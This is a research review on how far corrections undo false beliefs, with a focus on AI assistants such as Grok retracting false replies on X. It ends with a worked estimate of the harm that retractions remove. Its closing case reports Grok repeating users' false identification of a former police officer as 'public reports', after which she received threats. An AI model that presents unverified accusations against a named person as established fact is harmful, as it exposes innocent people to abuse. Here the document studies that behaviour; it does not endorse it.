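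Hey and colleagues also designed a test to distinguish between the two explanations. They gave 435 people a news report containing a claim and its retraction, each from either a journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who was speaking just before each statement, and others only afterwards, but before making their final judgments. The source's credibility should affect both groups if the effect arises purely when people search their memories, but only the first group if it arises while people are building an account of events.

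Credibility mattered only when people knew it beforehand. When they did, their understanding of events just after the retraction explained the whole effect of the first source's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's. This is strong evidence against an explanation based on retrieval alone. However, the researchers measured that understanding by stopping people to ask for their thoughts on the report, which may have led them to build a fuller account than they otherwise would have. Hey and colleagues also report some effects that the gap explanation can't account for.

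*Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third explanation, that a correction may not reverse what readers inferred from the false claim. This can happen even if they have forgotten nothing and aren't missing a cause. Someone who reads that a person committed fraud may conclude that the person is greedy and would cheat again. A correction that says the fraud never happened removes the evidence for these conclusions, but it doesn't say that the person is honest. In experiments with 263 American and 429 Dutch adults, corrections reversed belief in the false claim more easily than beliefs that participants had inferred from it. In the Dutch experiment, this was true of several formats of correction.

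This explanation fits accusations well. It is less useful for the warehouse fire, where the correction directly contradicts the idea that flammable materials in the closet caused the explosions. The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different false replies. The correct name for the hero of the Bondi Beach attack fills the gap left by the false one, but when a reply falsely claims that somebody celebrated children's deaths, the larger problem may be what readers have concluded about that person's character.

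Some readers also don't believe the correction. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which retracted claims continued to influence people notably more if they said they didn't believe the retraction. Excluding people who had forgotten the retraction made no difference. A person who doubts the correction and keeps using the claim may be trusting the wrong source, but they aren't making an error of memory or logic.

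### How much a typical correction removes

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, meaning it averages results across experiments. It combined 52 results from 6,878 participants. The false claims had very large effects on belief, with d between 2.41 and 3.08 depending on the analysis. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33, but people who read them were still influenced by the false claim, by 0.75 to 1.06 compared with people who had never read it.

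These ranges imply that corrections removed roughly half of the claims' effect. Dividing the effect of the corrections by the effect of the claims gives 37% to 55%. Dividing it by the sum of what the corrections removed and what remained gives 52% to 64%. The two methods give different results because the averages come from partly different experiments, so the share is approximate.

Effects this large are also partly due to the laboratory setting. Participants have no earlier opinion about an invented event and may know almost nothing about it beyond the false claim. Someone reading a thread will often have other information and may pay less attention to both the claim and the correction.

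False claims kept more of their influence after a correction when people had come up with reasons to support them. A user who reposts a false reply from Grok with their own argument for it may therefore be harder to correct than someone who only read the reply.

Later meta-analyses found more modest effects. According to Laurent and colleagues, Walter and Murphy (2018) found that corrections reduce belief in falsehoods by a moderate amount, and Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) found that the influence a falsehood keeps after correction is generally small but varies with the circumstances. The blog post *debunking works* (2020) summarises another meta-analysis, of experiments that corrected false health claims on social media. Those corrections often helped, usually by a small to moderate amount.

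A smaller remaining influence could mean that corrections work well or that the false claims had less effect to begin with. For example, a correction that halves a belief leaves less of it behind if the belief was weak before the correction.

### The dispute over science claims

The most pessimistic estimate comes from a study of false claims about science, such as the story that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 results from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, and concluded that debunking was, on average, unsuccessful. Their original estimate of d = 0.19 fell to 0.11 after they fixed errors in the data. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.26, so the true average could be zero.

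*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) showed that this null result came from pooling two different kinds of effect. The meta-analysis counted the drop in belief after a correction as positive and the false belief that remained as negative, so the pooled number does not measure how far corrections reduce belief.

Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 20 out of 100, a false article raises it to 60, and a correction lowers it to 40. Belief is now 20 points lower than it was before the correction, but still 20 points higher than it was before the article. Averaging −20 and +20 gives zero, even though the correction undid half of the article's effect.

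Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, had made the same objection a few months earlier and used the published data to separate the two effects. He got 0.48 for the reduction in belief and −0.39 for the influence that remained, both clearly different from zero. Chan and Albarracín's separate estimates, which assume a different relationship between results from the same study, are 0.39 and −0.34. On either pair of estimates, corrections appear to have removed a little over half of the false claims' effect, but Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages because the studies differ so much.

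In their response to Simmons, Chan and Albarracín agreed that their overall average does not show that corrections have no success. They had defined zero as the point where the effect of corrections and the falsehood's remaining influence balance. Replying to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) gave further reasons for combining the two effects. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so using every result gave them more data. The two sets of results also seemed to have opposite publication biases, with studies of ineffective corrections missing from one and studies of weak remaining influence missing from the other.

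These reasons explain the choice, but 0.11 still doesn't show whether corrections work. Combining two biased sets of results can hide the biases without removing them. If researchers leave weak results unpublished in both cases, the reduction in belief and the remaining influence are both probably smaller than the published averages.

The two sides also disagree about how often other researchers have misread the figure. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 18 used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same papers and counted six.

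Even the correct figure for science, 0.39, is far below the 1.14 to 1.33 in the 2017 meta-analysis. One likely reason is that people already have beliefs about vaccines or the climate, but not about a fictional warehouse. Chan and Albarracín found that corrections did worse on politically polarised subjects. In their reply, they also quote Walter and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis of fact-checks, which found that the effects shrank towards zero as experiments became more realistic. False replies about politics may therefore be harder to correct than the laboratory averages suggest.

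### The backfire effect

Researchers once feared that a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. People might defend a belief they felt was under attack, or the correction might make the false claim more familiar and so more believable. If this happened often, leaving a false reply alone would sometimes be better than correcting it.

The evidence now suggests that corrections rarely, if ever, backfire by strengthening belief in the falsehood. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen papers that failed to find the effect, several of them by the researchers who first reported it. In the largest test described there, by Wood and Porter in 2019, 10,100 people took part in five experiments on 52 corrections, none of which backfired. The meta-analysis of health claims on social media also found no sign of the effect.

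Vaccines once looked like an exception because a 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues reported that corrections could backfire. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried to reproduce the effect in *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation* and found no backfire from either familiarity with the false claim or fear. A few people may still react badly without it showing in the average, but worry about backfire is not a good reason for an assistant or a platform to withhold a correction.

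### How long a correction lasts

Most laboratory studies question people within an hour of the correction. For a false reply from an AI assistant, people's beliefs days or weeks later may matter more, for example when they vote or decide whether to take a medicine.

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments that questioned the same people repeatedly, with 6,983 participants in total. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the change had largely faded within two weeks. The researchers found no durable "belief echoes", which are attitudes that linger after people stop believing the claim that produced them.

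A correction's effect can fade because people who read it drift back towards the false claim, or because people who never read it gradually forget the claim and come to resemble those who did. The second kind of fading is harmless. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, found the first kind. People updated their beliefs extremely well at first but rarely kept the change, and those who had forgotten the correction were more likely to return to the false belief.

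Forgetting therefore seems to play a larger role over weeks than in the first hour, when people keep using a claim they know has been withdrawn. In their second experiment, Chae, Groeling and Song varied how long they waited before questioning participants, and gave some of them short "accuracy reminders" to bring the correction back to mind. The reminders made the correction's effect last significantly longer. A platform could send such reminders to people who had seen a false reply, but it would first have to identify them.

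### False claims about a person

In many studies, retractions work better on impressions of people than they do in the warehouse story. In an experiment by Ecker and Rodricks, participants read that a fictitious student had slapped his girlfriend. Those who then read a retraction rated him as favourably as people who had never read the accusation.

Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, looked harder for a lingering effect. In three experiments with about 300 Americans each, participants read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were neutral, but one described something bad he had done, and another made it more plausible. In the first experiment, participants read that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, and that he and his own wife had met with a marriage therapist. Some later read that he did not have the affair. The table shows how much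 less likeable participants rated John, on a seven-point scale, than a comparison group that read a neutral statement instead.

| False statement about John | Drop in likeability without a retraction | Drop remaining after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| He had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| He kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| He cut down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | None |

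Only the remaining drop of 0.31 for the dog was statistically significant, and even there the retraction had removed about four-fifths of the original drop. Pooling the three experiments gave a remaining drop of 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. A further test could not establish whether the remaining effects in the other two experiments were small enough to ignore, so a slight lingering dislike is still possible.

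Cohen and colleagues found a clearer lingering effect for politicians. In two experiments, about 950 Americans read invented social media posts about many fictional candidates. Some candidates were accused of misconduct in a post that a second post refuted, and others weren't accused. Participants rated the falsely accused candidates lower immediately afterwards, with d of about 0.5 in both experiments. The gap fell to 0.27 after roughly half an hour and was still 0.27 in the experiment with a follow-up two days later. Participants were also less likely to choose these candidates in a mock vote. These values of d compare each participant's ratings of different candidates, so they aren't on the same scale as differences between separate groups.

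After a delay, participants remembered the accusations better than the refutations. But the lower ratings persisted even for candidates whose posts they had correctly recognised. The effect did not vary with political orientation, but it was larger among people who relied more on intuition, knew less about digital media or were younger.

Several differences between the studies could explain the mixed results. Cohen and colleagues showed each person many candidates, which makes small effects easier to detect but also makes it harder for participants to keep track of who had done what. The effect of an accusation may also last longer when it fits what people already expect. Mickelberg and colleagues describe a study by Thorson in which a corrected allegation about a politician's donations continued to hurt him only among supporters of the other party. Another study found that a psychiatric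 diagnosis still affected how people judged the patient after it was withdrawn.

John and the student had no party or diagnosis that readers could hold against them. Targets of false replies often have such an association, because users call on Grok in arguments about politics and conflict. Readers who already dislike a group may more readily believe a false accusation against one of its members and have more trouble dismissing it afterwards. For a stranger with no such association, a clear retraction may undo nearly all of the damage to the opinions of people who read it.

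An experiment on false claims about a hospital suggests that an average of zero can hide lasting effects. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, 205 people who read a correction showed no remaining influence on average. However, their impression of the hospital stayed 0.47 points worse after negative claims and ended up 0.53 points below neutral after positive ones, as though they had marked the hospital down for undeserved praise. The two results cancelled out in the average because the study scored influence in the direction of the original claim.

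### Which corrections work better

The true explanation is the most useful thing a correction can include. In the warehouse experiment, evidence of arson reduced reliance on the original claim far more than a plain denial did. Hey and colleagues note that later studies also found weaker continued influence when a retraction supplied an alternative cause. Even then, some influence often remains. Chan and Albarracín also found that detailed corrections of science claims worked better than brief ones.

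Explaining how an error came about seems to help less than explaining what really happened. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) tested corrections that attributed a false claim to an honest mistake or to deliberate deception. Neither worked detectably better than simply identifying the claim as false. When xAI says that a faulty instruction caused Grok's posts, or Grok says that it relied on a fake website, this may help people decide how far to trust the assistant, but it doesn't tell them what really happened in the event they asked about.

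A correction can also safely restate the false claim, and doing so is probably better than leaving it out. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read short news reports about events such as a fire. Some later reports gave only the new cause, such as lightning, while others first reminded readers of the earlier claim that someone had set the fire deliberately. Students read faster with the reminder, perhaps because they could see at once which part of the story had changed. Earlier experiments had found that such reminders reduce the continued influence of the false claim, and Wong and colleagues see their results as further support for using them.

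Repeating the correction may also help, as may warning people in advance if the warning is specific enough. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) found that people relied less on a withdrawn claim if they had first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect. X's general advice to verify Grok's answers includes no such account.

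The order and layout of a correction seem to matter much less than its content. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared correction formats in four experiments and found only small differences as long as the main elements were present (*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*). They suggest that fact-checkers should focus more on reaching people likely to hold the false belief.

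All the main parts of a good correction fit easily into a reply on X. After Grok misidentified the photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza, for example, someone could have replied that she was not a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014, and that an Associated Press photographer had taken the picture at a community kitchen in Gaza in July 2025. Readers would then have known which claim was wrong and had a true account to replace it.

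For many false accusations, nobody can write a correction that identifies the right person. If Grok names the wrong man under a photograph of a street fight, the person correcting it may know only that the man in the photograph is someone else. Readers who still want to know who he is will then have only a denial.

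## Whether it matters who issues the correction

Readers who believed an assistant's false reply may also believe its self-correction, or they may trust an outsider more because the assistant has just been wrong. In the most direct comparison so far, who issued the correction had little visible effect on what people believed but a clearer effect on how much they trusted the assistant afterwards.

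### A chatbot that corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat online with Drew, a bot that asked about their day and their favourite food. In a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and participants rated their belief in it on a seven-point scale. After more small talk, Drew corrected the error for a third of the participants, an expert bot called Dr. Kerry corrected it for another third, and the rest read a correction on a web page.

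| Who issued the correction | Fall in belief | Trust in Drew afterwards | Drew's perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in the first column could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the three corrections work equally well. Judging from its test statistics, the analysis covered about 102 people, or 34 per group. With so few people, self-correction could plausibly have been one point less effective than Dr. Kerry's correction, or nearly one point more effective than the web page.

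The study also lacked a control group that received no correction. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because being asked about the same statement twice made them suspicious. A fall of almost three points is probably too large for this to be the main cause, but the study doesn't show how much of the fall the corrections produced.

The gap in trust was about 0.8 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. However, participants rated Drew only after the correction, so we don't know whether self-correction kept trust where it had been, raised it or just lowered it less. Their comments suggest why the groups differed. One person said Drew's willingness to check its own statements made it "appear more honest". Another, who had heard about the error from Dr. Kerry, decided Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

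People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew issued the correction. This effect is unlikely to make Grok's corrections much more effective, because most users in Bobek and colleagues' sample prompted Grok only once, and many people who read its replies in a thread have never talked to it.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories. They then told participants that the model had misled them, and GPT-4o rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale and fell by 19.2 after the correction, ending about six points below where it had started.

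Belief can fall below its starting point after a correction while the false claims still have some influence. In a comparison group, participants heard GPT-4o argue only against their theory, and their belief fell by 12.1 points. The people whom the model had first misled ended up about six points more inclined to believe their theory than this group. In a second experiment, which left the model's usual safeguards on, the gap was almost ten points. The two kinds of conversation covered different ground, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the continued influence effect.

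These experiments didn't compare corrections from different sources, and the researchers vouched for the correction by telling people which conversation had been misleading. When Grok gives contradictory answers on X, nobody with that authority tells readers which one to believe.

### When trust in the assistant is worth keeping

Self-correction's effect on trust is good for readers if what the assistant tells them next is likely to be true. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers would accept its next answer if it had corrected itself, and 45 would if somebody else had corrected it. Self-correction then leads 15 more readers to accept that answer, whether it is true or false. If nine in ten answers are true, this helps readers nine times for every time it misleads them. The ratio falls to two to one if a third are false, as with Grok's answers about the fake airport video.

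The assistant may also be least reliable when readers see it correct itself, because whatever caused the first error can still cause another. A reader who had just seen Grok correct the name of the Bondi Beach hero had good reason to be more careful than usual about its next answer on the attack.

Some of Drew's users concluded the opposite. One took the correction as a sign that Drew learns and updates its sources when it is wrong, although the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. People could make the same mistake about Grok, since a retraction in one thread doesn't normally change its answers in others.

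An outside correction may therefore help readers by making them more cautious, especially as Jones and colleagues found that people who got no feedback trusted a consistently wrong assistant about as much as a reliable one. But if an assistant is right about most claims, someone who stops believing it after one error will reject many accurate answers.

Drew also raised its error without being asked, whereas Grok usually corrects itself only after a user objects. Sen and Lee argue that self-correction preserves trust partly because it shows that a bot can find and fix its own mistakes. A bot that corrects itself only after an objection hasn't shown that it can find them, so it may gain less trust. The study also examined only one error per person, and repeated apologies may eventually stop preserving trust.

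### Readers who distrust the corrector

Drew had no reputation before the experiment, but many people already have an opinion of Grok or Elon Musk. That may be why, in the survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans and Democrats responded differently from each other to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to Perplexity's.

The paper also found that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite is true of Perplexity's bot. The person who asked Grok may therefore accept its self-correction more readily than other readers of the thread would. But the experiment tested fact-checks, and the summary of its results doesn't mention any case in which Grok withdrew its own answer, so a public admission of error could narrow or widen the party gap.

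Distrust can weaken a correction without making it useless. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the other party. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

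Conversations with ChatGPT lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning. That warning therefore reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28% (95% confidence interval, 16% to 40%). Even with the strongest warning, 22.1% of people fully reversed their view, compared with 34.4% without a warning.

People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. In a thread, other readers could see those arguments and might find them more convincing than the correction. Some readers may already treat Grok's name as a warning, but they would probably have been slower to believe its false reply too. The worst case may therefore be someone who trusted Grok when it made the error and has since stopped trusting it.

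A corrector's politics may matter more when the correction has to restore belief in something true. In experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots, He and colleagues found that a chatbot's politics made no detectable difference to how much a correct verdict reduced trust in false headlines. But in the first experiment, when a true headline was far from a participant's own politics, a correct verdict raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant than if it seemed more moderate. So if Grok wrongly calls a genuine photograph fake, readers who dislike what the photograph shows may be especially hard to convince that it is real when the correction comes from a source they consider hostile.

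Prior beliefs can also limit how well a correction works. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control and a correction from an automated fact-checker. After the correction, people still believed the claim more if it fitted their existing views. This tendency was weaker when the researchers described the fact-checker as 97% accurate rather than 67%, a figure close to what people expect of current AI systems.

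Grok would be hard to present as 97% accurate while it is correcting itself, because the reader has just seen it make a mistake. A correction from a source with a better record might work better on readers who wanted the false reply to be true. Sen and Lee's result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns spinach, a subject few people have strong political feelings about.

Whether a correction comes from AI seems to matter less than which AI it comes from. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact-checks still helped participants distinguish true claims from false ones when they were told that AI had been involved. In a 2025 study by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, people with little trust in news organisations responded better to warning labels from AI than to labels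 from other sources. An assistant might correct falsehoods more effectively than a newspaper for those readers.

### Bots and people in a simulated thread

Most of these experiments used private chats or surveys that did not resemble a social media thread. *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) came closer, using a simulated conversation on Reddit, a discussion site, in an experiment with 1,576 American parents. In the conversation, a user falsely claimed that the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, which protects against infections that can cause cancer, increases the risk of autoimmune diseases. Some parents saw a correction from an account called "AI_checker", and others saw the same correction from an ordinary user. A comparison group saw no thread.

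On a five-point scale where higher scores mean more accurate beliefs, the averages were 3.53 with the bot's correction, 3.34 with the user's and 3.26 in the comparison group. Only the average with the bot's correction differed significantly from the comparison group's. The bot and user averages didn't differ significantly from each other, so these results don't show that bots are better correctors.

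Many parents didn't notice or remember who had made the correction. Between 46% and 60% correctly identified the source, depending on which version of the thread they saw. If this is also true on X, the corrector's identity will matter less there than in an experiment that draws attention to it. However, Grok's name is more familiar than "AI_checker", so readers may remember it more often.

In other versions of the thread, a second user responded to the first correction with another false claim, that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Next, either the bot repeated its first correction, the bot answered the new claim directly, or a user answered it. None of these replies made a detectable difference. Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs resist change once a second false claim appears.

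The averages suggest a less discouraging explanation, which is that the second claim didn't mislead people in the first place, so there was little to correct. Parents who saw that claim without a correction scored 3.60 on it, almost the same as the 3.58 of parents who saw no thread. On the first claim, parents who saw the longer threads with a second correction scored 3.42 to 3.50, still above the comparison group's 3.26. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think the second claim wiped out the benefit of the first correction.

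### The evidence and the messenger

If a correction persuades people mainly through its evidence, who issues it should matter less. Some of the best evidence for this comes from research on conspiracy theories that began with a 2024 paper in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They reported that talking with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by 20% on average.

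*Science* has since issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems in a paper while the journal examines them. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors' description of how they screened participants did not match their published analysis. A coding error had also added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors say that a corrected analysis matches the original results in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was evaluating that analysis when it published the notice and does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

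Other experiments make it unlikely that these errors produced the main finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The original team has also replicated the effect with new participants. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can even counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging. This is relevant to Grok because many of its worst errors concern breaking news.

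*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examines why the conversations work. In two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers changed one feature at a time. The effect held up when they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, roughly halved the length of the AI's answers, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments. The researchers suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence.

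This fits the small differences between Drew, Dr. Kerry and the web page. It seems harder to reconcile with the 28% reduction from a warning of political bias, but people may accept that an AI wants to persuade them and still object if they think it works for the other party. The researchers had also planned the first of these experiments to detect a halving of the effect, so it could easily have missed a 28% reduction.

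The single message is the version closest to a reply on X, but the AI wrote it for one person after reading why that person believed the theory. Grok's self-correction can respond to the user who objected, but other readers may have believed the false reply for different reasons, which the correction won't address.

### Self-correction in front of an audience

Nobody appears to have tested how readers' beliefs change when an assistant corrects its own false reply in a public thread. Sen and Lee studied self-correction in private, and the false claims in the simulated Reddit thread came from people. Results from private settings may not apply to public threads, because readers there can see how the correction came about.

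If Grok changes its answer after a user argues with it, readers may suspect that it changed only because the user persisted. Their opinion of that user might then matter as much as their opinion of Grok. A link to a reliable source would give readers a reason to prefer the second answer even if they trust neither Grok nor the user.

An experiment could test whether self-correction makes people better at judging Grok's answers or just more willing to believe them. Participants would see a thread with a false reply from Grok, followed by a correction from Grok, another user or a Community Note, or by no correction. Researchers would need to measure trust in Grok before and after, then show participants another of its answers, true for some and false for others.

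In Sen and Lee's study, belief in the falsehood fell by similar amounts whoever made the correction. For now, then, there is little reason to delay a correction while looking for the ideal person to issue it. Most people who read a false reply probably never see a correction, so a platform is likely to gain more by showing corrections to more of these readers than by choosing a more persuasive messenger.

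## How much of the harm a retraction removes: a worked estimate

A retraction can keep later readers from seeing a false reply, and it can change the minds of people who have already read it. A simple formula adds the two effects together:

share of harm removed = p·k + (1 − p)·s·q·d

"Harm" here means false belief, added up over everyone who would have seen the reply if nobody had corrected it.

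| Term | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of views that would come after the correction | 0.2 |
| k | Share of those later views that the correction prevents | 0.5 |
| s | Share of earlier readers who see the correction | 0.1 |
| q | Share of the false belief that it removes in those who see it | 0.7 |
| d | Share of that effect that lasts | 0.5 |

Suppose 1,000 people would each see a false reply once. Under the assumed values, 800 read it before the correction, and the correction stops 100 of the other 200 from seeing it. Of the 800 earlier readers, 80 see the correction, which removes 70% of their false belief. Only half of that improvement lasts, so the lasting effect is 35%, equivalent to completely changing the minds of 28 people. Adding the 100 who never saw the reply gives 128 out of 1,000, so the correction removes about 13% of the harm.

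If 80% of earlier readers saw the correction instead of 10%, the total share of harm removed would rise to about 32%. If all of them saw it, the share would still be only 38%. Stopping half of such replies from being posted would prevent 50% of the harm, assuming those replies would have been as harmful on average as the rest.

### How quickly the views run out

The speed at which ordinary posts collect views gives a rough value for p. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked the view counts of about 5,000 posts for eleven hours in January 2023 and checked them again after a day. The median post took 79.5 minutes to get half of its first day's views. In another set of posts, the median view count was 3.75 times as high after 24 hours as after about 20 minutes, so roughly 27% of the first day's views came in the first 20 minutes.

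Both results fit a curve on which each doubling of a post's age adds about 12 percentage points to the share of views it has received. The table uses that curve to estimate p and keeps the other terms at their assumed values.

| Time from false reply to correction | Share of first-day views still to come (p) | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 86% | 43% |
| 1 hour | 55% | 29% |
| 7.3 hours | 21% | 13% |
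| 15 hours | 8% | 7% |

The last two delays come from research on Community Notes. In Wack and Warren's data, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. A note on Grok's own reply might take longer because fewer people would be there to rate it.

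The curve may not fit an assistant's replies well. Pfeffer and colleagues' sample included replies, but it predates Grok's arrival in threads. Views of a reply also depend on how many people are still opening the thread, and a post is typically about six hours old when a user asks Grok to verify it. The few replies that spread widely may keep getting views for much longer than the median post, which would leave more harm for a late correction to prevent.

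### The other four terms

The value of k depends on the form of correction. Deletion prevents nearly all later views of the original reply, so k is close to 1. A company that deleted a false reply after ten minutes would remove about 86% of the harm, even if no earlier reader learned of the deletion. Deleting it after 7.3 hours would remove only 21%.

For a Community Note, 0.5 is probably too high. Notes cut later reposts by about 46% to 62%, but they reduce views by less, and most of Grok's replies have no reposts to prevent. But the formula also leaves out the benefit of warning people who still see the reply. If everyone who saw the reply after the note appeared also read the note and lost 70% of the false belief, the share of harm removed would rise from 13% to about 20%.

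A self-correction leaves the false reply in place. If it prevented no views and warned no later readers, and the other assumptions held, it would remove 2.8% of the harm.

Nobody has measured s for an assistant's replies. If s is 3%, the upper limit for readers of matching fact-checks in the 2016 US election, the total falls to about 11%, and nearly all of that comes from views the correction prevented.

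The evidence for q is better. Corrections remove roughly half of a false claim's effect in many laboratory studies, and about four-fifths or more in some studies of accusations against a stranger, so 0.7 is a reasonable middle value. None of these experiments tested an assistant withdrawing its own reply in a public thread.

The last term, d, is hard to estimate. Fact-checks had largely lost their effect within two weeks in Chae, Groeling and Song's experiments, which suggests a value below 0.5, unless uncorrected readers had forgotten the claim. Suppose the claim raises belief by 20 points at first and by 10 points two weeks later, while the correction lowers belief by 14 points and then by 7. The correction's effect has halved, but it still removes 70% of the harm that would otherwise exist at that time, so d should be 1. To measure d properly, researchers would have to follow corrected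 readers, uncorrected readers and people who never saw the claim.

If we use the lowest of these figures for k and s, 46% and 3%, and set q at one half, the total is about 10%. This estimate is close to the original 13%, but it is for a hypothetical note and is based mostly on studies of other kinds of posts.

### What would raise the total most

Raising each term to 1 in turn, while leaving the others at their assumed values, shows which improvement would help most. The total rises to 14% for q, 16% for d, 23% for k, 38% for s and 50% for p. A correction that completely and permanently persuaded everyone who read it would remove only 18% of the harm, because so few earlier readers would see it.

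The total therefore depends most on p, which in practice means how soon the correction arrives. But a fast correction does little if later readers don't notice it. Once most views have happened, the biggest possible gain comes from showing the correction to more of the earlier readers. Better wording helps mainly once those readers see it.

All of these figures generously assume that somebody corrects the reply. In Wack and Warren's data, 3.3% of questioned posts had displayed notes, and those posts had 5.3% of all the likes. If notes covered 5.3% of the harm from false replies and removed 13% of that, they would remove about 0.7% of the total. Notes probably cover a far smaller share of Grok's own replies.

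Even a widely viewed falsehood can go without a visible correction. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta examined 29 posts that spread a false rumour about the election and together had about 25 million views. Contributors wrote 60 notes on these posts, 51 of which debunked the rumour. None of the 60 reached the "helpful" status needed to be shown publicly, so Community Notes removed none of the harm for readers of those posts.

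### A former police officer in a safe house

By 4 June 2026, police in the south of England had moved Christi Hill to a safe location because people online had wrongly connected her with the death of Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student. Nowak was stabbed in Southampton in December 2025. His killer told police that Nowak had racially abused him, and body-camera footage showed officers handcuffing Nowak as he lay dying. Hill had left the force in April 2024 and was not one of those officers.

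The error began when X users shared an old photograph of Hill and a former colleague. Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online* traced the pictures to articles about their nomination for police bravery awards. Grok then repeated the names. V2 Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* (2026) reports that Grok's reply attributed Hill's name to "public reports and identifications", which made the users' guesses sound like established fact.

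In an interview for Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, Hill said she saw one or two derogatory comments at first and wasn't very worried. Four to five hours later, she said, thousands of people were misidentifying her and others, and some wrote that she should not be alive.

Hampshire Police Federation, a staff association, confirmed that neither Hill nor her former colleague had been involved. Grok's false reply appeared to have been taken down by 4 June, and Grok later acknowledged the error. These corrections may have prevented further abuse and helped Hill return home sooner, but they could not undo the threats or the days she spent in fear. Under the formula, all the harm would have counted as removed if every reader had seen a correction the next day and fully believed it.

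The formula also treats harm as proportional to the number of people who believe the claim, which is wrong for threats of violence. If a correction had cut the number of people who blamed Hill from 10,000 to 100, a 99% reduction, one violent person among the 100 could still have made it unsafe for her to go home.

It is unclear how much of this harm Grok caused. Users were already naming Hill, and some of her abusers may never have seen its reply. Preventing that reply might have slowed the rumour without stopping it, and Grok's retraction could not remove what users had written themselves.

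### Readers, copies and trust

The formula treats all readers alike, but the people who see a correction may not be the ones who need it. Suppose 40 of 100 earlier readers believed the false reply and ten see the correction. If those ten are typical, four of them believed it. If they are mostly people who had doubted it, perhaps only one believed it, and the correction does a quarter as much good among earlier readers. The correction could also do more good than the formula implies, because the user who asked the question may be the most likely both to believe the answer and to return to the thread.

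If screenshots of a false reply get as many views as the original and no correction reaches the people who see them, the share of harm removed falls from 13% to about 6%.

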